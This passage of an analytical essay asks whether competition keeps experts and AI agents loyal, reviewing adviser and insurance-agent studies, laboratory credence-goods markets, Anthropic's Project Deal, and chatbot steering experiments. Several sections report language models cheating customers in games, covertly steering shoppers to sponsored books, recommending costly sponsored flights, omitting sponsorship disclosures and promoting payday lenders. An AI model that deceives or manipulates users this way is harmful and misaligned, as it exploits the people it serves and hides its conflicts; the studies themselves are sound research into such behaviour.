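Egan and colleagues favour the explanation that competition did not eliminate misconduct because many clients don't know that misconduct records exist or can't interpret them. In their account, some firms use a clean reputation to attract sophisticated clients, while others serve everyone else. At some of the largest firms more than 15% of advisers had a record, while at others fewer than 1% did. Misconduct was more common at firms with ordinary retail customers, and in counties whose residents were older, less educated and wealthier. Egan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, but it weakens the idea that a few careful customers will discipline a market for everybody, because those customers may go elsewhere and leave the dishonest firms with the ones who don't check.

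### Auditors who posed as clients

BrokerCheck covers only misconduct that somebody complained about or a regulator pursued. An adviser who recommends an expensive fund when a cheap one would do has usually broken no rule, and the database doesn't record the recommendation.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors to financial advisers to pose as clients with different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for the adviser, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others ran against the adviser's interests, for example because they consisted of index funds with very low fees. An impartial adviser would have discouraged the mistake and left the index funds alone. The advisers tended to encourage clients to chase returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even on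 clients who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

Schoar later told Congress that honest advisers can find it hard to compete when clients are poorly informed, because less scrupulous advisers can attract those clients with exaggerated claims. For example, an adviser who tells a client that his favourite fund was probably lucky may lose him to one who praises the choice. The same problem appeared in the simulations in *Moloch's Bargain*, where the models that competed for customers became more deceptive.

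Competition did better in India. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) reports a series of field experiments on life insurance agents, which took place in Chennai in 2010 and 2011 according to J-PAL's project summary, *Bad Advice*. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that were *strictly dominated*, meaning that the customer could have bought something better in every respect that mattered to him. The product was typically whole life insurance, which bundles cover with savings and paid the agent a high commission. The customer could instead have bought plain insurance for a fixed term and saved the difference himself. Agents also went along with uninformed customers' beliefs, even when they were wrong.

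*Competition, commission disclosure improve quality of advice* (2013), in the Indian trade publication Cafemutual, reports that only 9% of the agents gave suitable advice, but that agents gave better advice when they faced competition. A plausible reason is that a customer who also talks to a second agent may learn what is wrong with the first one's product. The second agent shows the customer an alternative that the first did not, as multihoming would for the user of an AI agent. But an improvement from such a low level can still leave most customers with bad advice.

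When a new rule forced agents to disclose the commission on one product, they began recommending other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover, so disclosure worked less well than Cafemutual's headline suggests. An AI travel agent that had to disclose its hotel commissions could similarly start recommending car hire with high commissions that it didn't have to disclose.

### A laboratory market where each remedy could be tested alone

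These trades differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which remedy would have helped. Dulleck and colleagues therefore built a small market in the laboratory, with 936 students as buyers and sellers, and changed one condition at a time.

They distinguished three ways an expert can cheat. *Overtreatment* means doing more than the customer needs, as when a mechanic replaces parts that were fine. *Undertreatment* means doing too little, so that the customer pays and the car still doesn't run. *Overcharging* means doing the right work but billing for more, such as a new filter the mechanic never fitted. An AI agent could similarly buy a flexible ticket for someone whose plans are certain, send one form letter in a dispute that needed ten, or bill for a search of fifty hotels after looking at five. The booking at $180 instead of $150 is closest to overcharging, because the traveller got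 a suitable room but paid too much for it.

The students played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. In each round a customer had a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. The full treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, and the cheap one cost 2 points and solved only small problems. A customer whose problem was solved earned 10 points minus the price. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. Sellers posted a price for each treatment before the customers decided whether to buy.

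Dulleck and colleagues then tested all 16 combinations of four conditions. Under *liability*, the seller had to solve the problem. Under *verifiability*, the customer could see which treatment the seller had provided, but not whether it was the right one. The seller could charge only for that treatment. With *reputation*, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but did not learn how other customers had fared. With *competition*, customers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose one, instead of facing one the experimenters had picked at random.

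In the table of main results, a dash marks a kind of fraud that the rules made impossible. A customer who never traded would have had 1.6 points, which is the baseline for the last column.

| Rules of the market | Price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, one seller | 7.1 | 53% | 88% | 1.0 |
| No safeguards, reputation | 7.1 | 56% | 62% | 0.8 |
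| No safeguards, competition | 5.4 | 73% | 79% | 1.2 |
| No safeguards, competition and reputation | 5.8 | 64% | 62% | 0.9 |
| Verifiability, one seller | 6.4 | 60% | – | 1.1 |
| Verifiability, competition | 5.2 | 53% | – | 2.2 |
| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 5.6 | 36% | – | 2.6 |
| Liability, one seller | 7.8 | – | 75% | 2.1 |
| Liability, competition | 5.4 | – | 70% | 4.6 |

Without safeguards, competition cut prices by about a quarter and drew in many more customers, but it did not make sellers more honest. Undertreatment appeared worse with competition, but the difference was not statistically significant. Customers earned less on average than if they had all stayed out of the market.

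The posted prices suggest why. In the offers that customers accepted under competition, the average price of the full treatment was 5.7, below the 6 it cost to provide. A seller who gave the full treatment at that price lost 0.3 points, while one who charged the same price but gave the cheap treatment made 3.7. Customers chose the seller with the lowest price for the full treatment about two thirds of the time, so a seller who charged enough to cover its cost risked having no customers. Klein and Leffler's warning that a firm with no margin has nothing to lose by cheating applies almost exactly, except that these sellers would have lost money by being honest.

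Fraud also survived even though customers could detect the worst of it. A customer who paid and still had a problem knew that the seller had undertreated him. But a seller who always gave the cheap treatment still satisfied the half of his customers who had small problems. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which customers always needed high quality and so always found out when they didn't get it. Reputation and competition both had large effects there. This contrast may be the clearest experimental evidence of how much those effects depend on customers noticing poor quality.

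Liability, which required sellers to solve the customer's problem, made the greatest difference. With one seller and no safeguards, the groups achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade, and liability raised this to 84%. Once liability was in place, competition more than doubled customers' profits. Sellers still overcharged most of the time when they could, but prices were now low enough that the overcharging didn't matter much.

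Verifiability alone achieved nothing, although theorists had predicted that it would work as well as liability. Combining it with competition and reputation brought undertreatment down to 36% and left customers clearly better off than if they had stayed out of the market. That is still a lot of fraud, but it was the best result in the experiment for a market without liability.

### Language models as the experts

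*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same costs and payoffs in experiments where a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in 2024), played the expert. Each market lasted one round, so nobody could build a reputation.

Human experts in these markets were fairly honest. Even without safeguards, only 15% to 20% overcharged, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one customer. Claude, instructed to maximise the expert's payoff, always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the full one. Human customers were warier of models, and 44% to 50% approached one, compared with 66% who approached a human expert. The model still earned more than the human experts had, at the customers' expense. An expert who cares about money therefore has a reason to hand the work to the model, even though doing so drives some customers away.

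Erlei then let human experts decide whether to hand their decisions to the model. In one version, the model always pursued the expert's own payoff. In another, the expert could choose the model's objective, such as fairness alone or the highest total payoff for expert and customer. Most experts delegated, and slightly more than half of those who could choose an objective picked one that took the customer into account.

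All customers saw the prices and knew which experts were using a model, but only some also saw the model's objective. The experts didn't know that anyone might see it, so disclosure could affect only how customers behaved. The average incomes below are for markets without liability or verifiability.

| Models' objectives | Shown to customers? | Customer's income | Expert's income |
|---|---|---|---|
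| Chosen by each expert | Yes | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by each expert | No | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's own payoff | Yes | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's own payoff | No | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose the model's objective and customers couldn't see it, 53% of customers went to a self-interested model. That share fell to 11% when customers could see the objective, while the share who went to a model that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

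The self-interested model had been popular because it looked cheap. It charged 3 points for the cheap treatment and 5 for the full one, while the model that maximised the total payoff charged 4 and 8. But customers of the self-interested model always paid 5 for an even chance of a solution worth 10, so on average they gained nothing. If the other model treated and charged honestly, its customers got a solution for an average price of 6, a gain of 4 points. Disclosure let customers judge the models on more than price, which customers in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues could not do.

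Disclosure helped even when every model was self-interested. Some customers then left the market, and others switched to human experts, whose share rose from 20% to 53%. But experts as a group earned most when all the models were self-interested and nobody could tell, so an industry in that position has little reason to disclose it.

Of all the evidence on experts and their clients, this comes closest to showing that competition can make AI agents loyal. But the result depended on customers being able to see which models were disloyal, having no previous provider to leave, and usually having a more loyal expert to choose. Most importantly, it depended on the disclosure being true, which Erlei ensured by showing customers the same instruction that he gave the model. A real provider can advertise an agent that puts users first but instruct it differently, or instruct it as advertised but let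 it choose only from hotels that pay commission. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary before customers can trust such disclosures.

### When the customer is a model too

People may eventually let their own AI agents choose experts for them. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, playing both experts and customers. Some of their markets lasted one round, and others lasted 16, like those of Dulleck and colleagues.

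In the longer markets, experts cut their prices in the first few rounds, and nearly all the AI customers bought once prices were low enough. The customers paid little attention to whether the prices gave the expert a reason to cheat. In markets with competition but no other safeguards, experts without a stated objective undertreated almost every customer who had a big problem, while the students undertreated 73% of them. Experts instructed to care about fairness undertreated such customers less than 2% of the time. Trade was also much more concentrated. A seller with any customers had an average of three out of four, about twice as many as in the human markets, so the cheapest expert tended to serve almost everyone.

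Letting customers recognise experts had inconsistent effects. It raised customers' total income from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated objective, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when the experts were explicitly self-interested. Customers could have had $102 by staying out of the market. They kept buying from experts who had cheated them, which weakens the case for relying on a user's own agent to keep other agents honest.

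I would not infer from this that GPT-5.1 cheats its ordinary users. The instructions told it to play a role in a game against "Player B", which may encourage ruthlessness, and newer models may be better at spotting bad incentives. But the difference in results between the objectives was very large, which suggests that the provider's choice of objective could matter more than the number of rivals.

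### What is different about AI agents

Testers can detect quite small biases in an AI agent because they can repeat a request as often as they like. Suppose an agent picks the hotel that pays commission 60% of the time, when an impartial one would pick it 50% of the time. With twenty trials, which is a lot of visits for a human auditor, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. With a thousand trials, it is 1.6 points and the bias is obvious. Testers can also compare the agent's choices with and without a commission, whereas Levitt and Syverson had to rely on cases where estate agents sold their own homes.

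Agents can also keep a complete log of what they did. In the laboratory experiments, this kind of verifiability had no effect by itself because customers could see which treatment they received but not whether they had needed it. A log that lists the hotels the agent looked at could also let a second agent check whether the choice was reasonable, which amounts to a cheap second diagnosis. This works only if the user can obtain the log and the cheaper hotel was on the list.

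Once somebody finds a problem, it can also be fixed more thoroughly in an AI model than among human advisers. A provider can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas an adviser dismissed for dishonesty has a fair chance of advising another firm's clients within a year.

The same uniformity makes a bad decision more harmful, because if a provider decides that its agent should steer users, all of its users get an agent that does so. Human experts differ from one another, so a client has some chance of finding an honest one by luck. In the laboratory, 27% of the students who sold without safeguards or competition provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

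The harm to each user may also be too small for anyone to pursue. A client who has lost $40,000 to a financial adviser has good reason to complain, and complaints of this kind filled much of BrokerCheck. The traveller in the hotel example lost $90. If this happened to a million travellers a year, together they would lose $90 million and the provider would collect $24 million in commissions, but hardly any of them would spend an afternoon finding out why.

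A tester could make a thousand bookings to find out for users whether an agent steers them toward options that pay commissions. The record of financial advisers suggests that this would mainly help the users who read the results, unless the provider had to offer everyone the same agent. A large company that buys agents for its staff can run its own tests and insist on an agent that takes no commissions, but the provider can still steer people who use its free version at home.

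## Anthropic's marketplace test: people with weaker agents did not notice

A client who sells a house through an impatient estate agent never learns what a patient one would have got for it. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic set up a small market that allowed this kind of comparison, because the same people's belongings went on sale four times, with different agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the stronger agents got better prices, and that people with weaker agents rated their deals just as highly.

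None of these agents could earn a commission, so the experiment tested their ability rather than their loyalty. But competition can reward a more skilful or more loyal agent only if somebody can tell that it is better.

### Four copies of one market

Anthropic recruited 69 of its own employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into written instructions for each person's agent. At one employee's request, an agent talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck".

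The agents then traded on the company's Slack. They took turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees could not step in, and the agents did not consult them, even before agreeing to a price.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference in results should come from the models and not from the people. Participants did not know how the markets differed, or which one was real, until they had completed a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent.

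### What the stronger model gained

In the real market, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The table shows how people fared with Opus compared with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
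| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| Which run people preferred | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | 0.345 |

The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth about an eighth of the average price per item. The average person in the real market bought 2.7 items and sold 2.7. At that rate, the two price differences add up to about $14 per person, not counting the extra deals.

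The price estimates compare the same item across the four markets, so differences between items, such as a snowboard and ping-pong balls, don't distort them. For example, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the deals did not occur at random, so the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Finding those opportunities is also part of an agent's job for its user, however.

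Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when they sold to other Opus agents. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model after adjusting for the item, so much of the gap probably reflects differences in what the agents were trading.

Telling an agent to bargain harder did not help much. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Participants therefore had no obvious way to make up for a weak agent with tough instructions. Anthropic notes that these results are somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.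 But toughness may be the wrong strategy. MIT Sloan describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by participants from over 40 countries. Ruthless agents did not do best, though many participants had expected them to.

### What the participants noticed

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rate the deals' fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Fair deals would produce an average close to 4, but so would a mixture of deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

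Participants also ranked the four runs from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked it lower. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

A sample of 28 is too small to show that people were indifferent. The true share who would prefer their Opus run could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, and if it were 60%, a test of this size would detect the preference only about 15% of the time. The satisfaction ratings are similarly imprecise and are compatible with an advantage for Opus of up to about 0.7 points out of 7. "Did not notice" is a fair description of the ratings, but a larger survey might well find that people noticed a small difference.

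The ranking also reflects everything a person bought and sold, not just the prices. Suppose Haiku overpaid by $5 for a lamp that a participant loves, while Opus got an excellent price on a jigsaw puzzle she doesn't much want. She would sensibly rank the Haiku run higher. If she had seen the same lamp at two prices, she would easily have chosen the lower one.

One participant came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. This happened in the real market, where agents ran on Opus, so the experiment's most obvious mistake came from the stronger model. The weaker model's losses were harder to notice because they were spread over many deals that looked reasonable.

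### How many purchases a user would need

The seller of the ruby could compare $35 with $65 only because Anthropic had built several markets and put the same ruby in each. Ordinarily he would have sold it once, through one agent, and seen only that price. He would have had little reason to suspect that he could have got $65, since a second-hand ruby has no list price and $35 is a plausible amount for one.

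A determined user could try to find out by using two agents for a long time and comparing the average prices. How long this takes depends on d, the difference between the agents, and on σ, the standard deviation of prices for comparable items, which measures how much they vary for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of purchases needed with each agent is about

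**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²**

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Suppose that one agent pays $2.50 less than the other, about what Opus saved its buyers, and that prices for comparable items vary with a standard deviation of $10, which is an assumption. Then n = 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 6.25, or about 250 purchases with each agent. Somebody who bought one thing a week through each would need almost five years. The agents themselves would not stay the same for that long. By April 2026, less than five months after the experiment, Anthropic was already calling Opus 4.5 its "then-frontier" model.

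If one agent were worse by $10 an item instead of $2.50, the user would need only 16 purchases with each, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. The number also depends heavily on what the user is buying. For standard goods whose prices vary by only $2, about ten purchases with each agent would be enough to detect the $2.50 difference.

Comparing the two agents' prices for the same item removes much of the variation. Anthropic did this with 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). These figures imply that the price differences had a standard deviation of about $9, so it would still take around 100 items to detect an average difference of $2.50.

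But a user with two quotes can save money without statistics by taking the better one each time. Multihoming therefore protects her on that purchase, although she learns little about which agent to trust when she goes back to using only one.

The threshold t in the adapted version of Theorem 6 is the smallest improvement that would make a user switch. For most users, then, t is probably well above $2.50 an item. If a rival offered an agent that was better than their current one by as much as Opus was better than Haiku, few people would discover this from their own purchases.

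### Later studies of unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a short chat about what each person liked to read. The researchers reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

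A user who gets a poor result also can't tell whether the agent bargained badly or never understood what she wanted. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented.

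Outside evidence comes mostly from simulations. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues that Anthropic cites as having similar findings, reports that models with more parameters got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. On an average Project Deal item, 2% is 40 cents, and under the same assumptions as before, a user would need nearly 10,000 purchases with each agent to detect the difference. Anyone would notice one failure in the same study, in which an agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900.

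Models from other companies also differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models from several companies run a simulated business for a year and measured what share of the money open to bargaining with suppliers each one kept. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, kept 60%, a difference of about $2 for every $10 open to bargaining. Yet every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it completed with honest suppliers, so an owner who judged the agents by whether they closed deals would have thought they were all excellent.

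Buying the largest model doesn't guarantee a user the best negotiator. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that bigger models bargained better within Google's Gemini series, but not across all the models it tested. Specialised training may matter more. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters captured 24% of the available surplus for the seller before training and 49% afterwards, while two models with at least a trillion parameters captured about 35% each. A large shop could afford to train a selling agent this way, so a customer with a good general-purpose assistant may still be at a disadvantage.

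More evidence is coming from a Yale University analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale's announcement does not name the models or the winner.

### From a weak agent to a disloyal one

Project Deal was a small experiment with unusual participants. They were colleagues at Anthropic who had volunteered to let an AI trade their possessions, the company gave them money to spend, and most of the items were cheap. People buying a car with their own savings would examine the price more carefully. But employees of an AI company should be better than most people at judging an AI agent, and these employees saw the results of all four markets side by side, which ordinary customers do not.

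The participants may also have been satisfied for reasons that had little to do with price. The agents let them sell things they no longer wanted with almost no effort, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to accept somewhat worse decisions to save effort, and both models saved them the same amount.

The experiment still bears on disloyalty because a seller whose agent gets $38 for the bike sees the same plausible price and polite record of the haggling whether the agent bargained badly or favoured the buyer on purpose. Project Deal also reproduces one form of disloyalty almost exactly: a provider could charge for its best model and quietly run a cheaper one. This is the fraud in Klein and Leffler's model, where buyers find out, but the survey results suggest that many users of AI agents would not.

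In some respects disloyalty should be easier to catch than incompetence. It leaves a pattern for outside testers to find, and perhaps contracts and payments that an employee could leak. Users would also be angrier about it, and so more likely to leave. But a disloyal agent can defend a bad choice, and people tend to go along with an agent's recommendations. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on questions that often had more than one reasonable answer. 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour.

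A company that supplies the agents on both sides, as Anthropic did here, has a further conflict of interest. In the mixed markets, whatever an Opus agent gained on price came from the other party. Such a provider could sell some customers an advantage over others, for instance by giving paying users the stronger model. It also has to decide how hard its agents should bargain against its other customers. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

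The most important difference is that a disloyal provider can choose how much to take. Haiku's limitations determined the size of its losses, whereas a provider that steers users can keep each user's loss too small to notice. If it took $1.25 an item instead of $2.50, it would make half as much, but a user would need about 1,000 purchases with each agent to detect the difference instead of 250.

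## The bookshop experiment: few buyers noticed a chatbot steering them

Anthropic's agents were unequal, but none had instructions to work against its user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied chatbots instructed to steer their customers. They built an online bookshop and recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, averaging $7.40, and picked one to receive as a gift.

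The shop secretly chose a random fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored. Because the choice was random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Without any steering, about 20% of participants would have picked one.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the shop, chosen at random. The first had an ordinary search box, with two sponsored books at the top of every page of ten results. In the other four, participants talked to a chatbot that retrieved five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The neutral chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book in the same plain way. The persuading chatbot was told to nudge customers toward sponsored books. The labelled chatbot was told to do the same, but the shop warned participants that some products would be promoted and put a "Sponsored" label beside them. The concealing chatbot was told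 to persuade customers without letting them notice. The chatbots ran on models from five rival companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Experience (1 to 5) | Kept the book, before and after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search box | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.85 | 33%, 32% |
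| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 | 30%, 27% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 4.16 | 38%, 32% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 4.03 | 39%, 34% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 4.08 | 38%, 33% |

Putting sponsored books first, whether in search results or in a chat, made little difference to how many customers chose one. But when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 34 more out of every 100 customers chose a sponsored book than with the neutral chatbot. The effect was about the same for all five models.

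### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system favoured. A participant's *detection score* is the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

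The persuading chatbot's average score was only 17.9%, mainly because few of its customers noticed any bias. Only 22.3% reported any, and they were right about 80% of the books they named.

Even with the search box, 11.7% of participants reported bias, though their guesses about which books it favoured were little better than chance. With the concealing chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, which is not reliably different from the 10.7% for the neutral one. If the true rates are close to these, a reviewer who relied on such reports alone would need answers from about 1,100 customers of each chatbot to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. A large review site could manage that, as long as it surveyed all customers instead of relying on unprompted complaints.

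The labels and the warning raised awareness, but 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2%. That drop could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a drop of up to 15 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have noticed the promotion but seen no point in reporting it because the shop had openly announced it, so more than the measured 35.1% may have known.

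These low detection rates don't by themselves rule out competition keeping providers honest. For the traveller who brings in $5 a month, honesty is more profitable once about 2.1% of steered users leave each month. The persuading chatbot led about 12 more customers in every 100 to report bias than the neutral one did. If people used the bookshop once a month and one in five of those extra customers left, that would be just enough. For the traveller who brings in 20 cents a month, 53% of steered users would have to leave each month, and even the labelled chatbot made only 40% of customers suspicious.

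Concealing persuasion doesn't obviously improve the provider's position, because it also reduces sales. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 points, and concealed persuasion raised it by 14. Open persuasion raised the detection score by about 14 points and concealed persuasion by 6, so concealment shrank both effects in much the same proportion. Whether honesty is profitable depends on how many users leave relative to what the provider gains from persuasion, and concealment would hardly change that ratio if departures rose in proportion to detection. But these estimates are imprecise, and the concealing chatbot may not have made anyone more suspicious than the neutral one did.

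These results come from a single session. Customers who return every month would have more chances to notice the steering, but they might also come to trust the chatbot. Also, nobody would ask real customers right after a purchase whether the shop had been biased.

### Steering without lying

Salvi and colleagues used three newer language models to code the recommendations for eleven persuasion techniques, and checked a sample against human judgements. The persuading chatbot used glowing language for nearly every sponsored book and often tied the book to the customer's stated tastes. It added caveats and warnings to the other books, and wrote an average of 67 fewer words about each of them. Demonstrably false claims were rare.

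Disparaging the alternatives seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored book. The strongest predictors of a customer choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and unenthusiastic descriptions of them. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own techniques and may have adapted them to customers who were easy to persuade.

If it is right, though, showing users the alternatives gives them only limited protection. The traveller in the hotel example never saw the cheaper room, but the bookshop's customers had the alternatives on the screen and still relied on the chatbot to tell them which were worth reading. Because a dull description of a good book isn't a lie, a disappointed customer would also struggle to prove wrongdoing.

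### Satisfied customers

Steering will lower a provider's rating only if it makes customers less satisfied, and in the bookshop it apparently did not. The persuading chatbot and the neutral one both averaged 4.16 for overall experience, with a margin of error of about 0.13 on the difference. All four chatbots scored higher than the search box, which averaged 3.85.

A shop that replaced its search page with a steering chatbot would therefore probably see its ratings go up, because customers like the conversation and don't mark it down for the steering. A competitor with an honest chatbot could match that rating but would have no obvious way to beat it. The labelled chatbot had the lowest rating of the four, at 4.03. It may have scored below the unlabelled version by chance, but the ratings show no sign that customers reward openness.

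An average can obscure a minority who were angry, and perhaps the people who noticed the steering would have abandoned a real shop. Participants in the chatbot versions were also somewhat less attached to their books once they learned the truth. Salvi and colleagues take this as a warning to the industry that trust in a chatbot may be fragile once its commercial purpose comes out. This gives some support to the idea that publicity can hurt a provider when its customers don't punish it themselves.

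### Whether the buyers lost anything

It is debatable whether the steering harmed anyone. To find out how much participants valued their choices, the researchers offered each person $1 in place of the book. About 38% of those who used the persuading chatbot kept the book, compared with 30% for the neutral chatbot and 33% for the search box. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everybody decide again. Of the roughly 150 people who had kept a book from the persuading chatbot, 26 switched to the dollar and about five in six still kept the book.

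Many readers have no particular book in mind and may welcome an enthusiastic recommendation. If a sponsored book is as good as any other, the customer gets something to read, the publisher gets a sale, and the provider can offer the chatbot for free.

The offer of a dollar can't settle the matter, however. In every version of the shop, most participants preferred $1 to a book that cost about $7, so they can't have cared much which book they got, and people who don't care are easy to steer. The book was also free to them, so nobody could overpay as the traveller did. Most importantly, they chose between the dollar and the book before reading it. A chatbot that calls a novel unforgettable will raise the value a customer puts on it, whether or not she will like it. Because of a logistical problem, participants eventually received the price of the book instead of the book, so the experiment couldn't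 show whether they would have enjoyed it.

Steering is clearly harmful when it leads people away from a right answer. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment in which people made decisions with help from a language model, in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the correct choice. When the researchers corrupted the model's sources and instructed it to slant the evidence, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. The accuracy of AI agents making the same decisions on a person's behalf fell by up to 28 points.

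### When the provider only drops a hint

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade. A provider might instead tell a model who its sponsors are and let the model decide whether to favour them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models in that situation. In each trial, the model served customers of a flight-booking company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. Its *system prompt*, the provider's standing instructions, which the user does not see, encouraged it to favour those airlines but did not require this. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one from an ordinary airline or one from a sponsor at nearly twice the price.

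Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Wu and colleagues also tested other conflicts of interest. In one, the customer asked to book a particular flight, and the researchers checked whether a model that brought up a sponsored alternative also disclosed the sponsorship. In another, the customer was in financial trouble, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the customer's benefit.

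| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83% | 37% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37% | 70% | over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The models differ enough that a user could gain by switching, which is good news for competition. But the ranking depends on the test, so a user looking for the most loyal model would have to know which kind of disloyalty she was likely to face. Claude was the least likely of these four to recommend the expensive flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, yet it was the most likely to leave out the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 never advertised a sponsored study service to students whose maths problem it had just solved, while Claude did so a quarter of the time.

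In the bookshop, by contrast, the five models were about equally persuasive. The two experiments measured different things, but they suggest that a model's own tendencies matter much less when the provider gives it an order than when the provider only hints at what it wants. A user can find out which model an agent runs on more easily than what its provider has told it to do.

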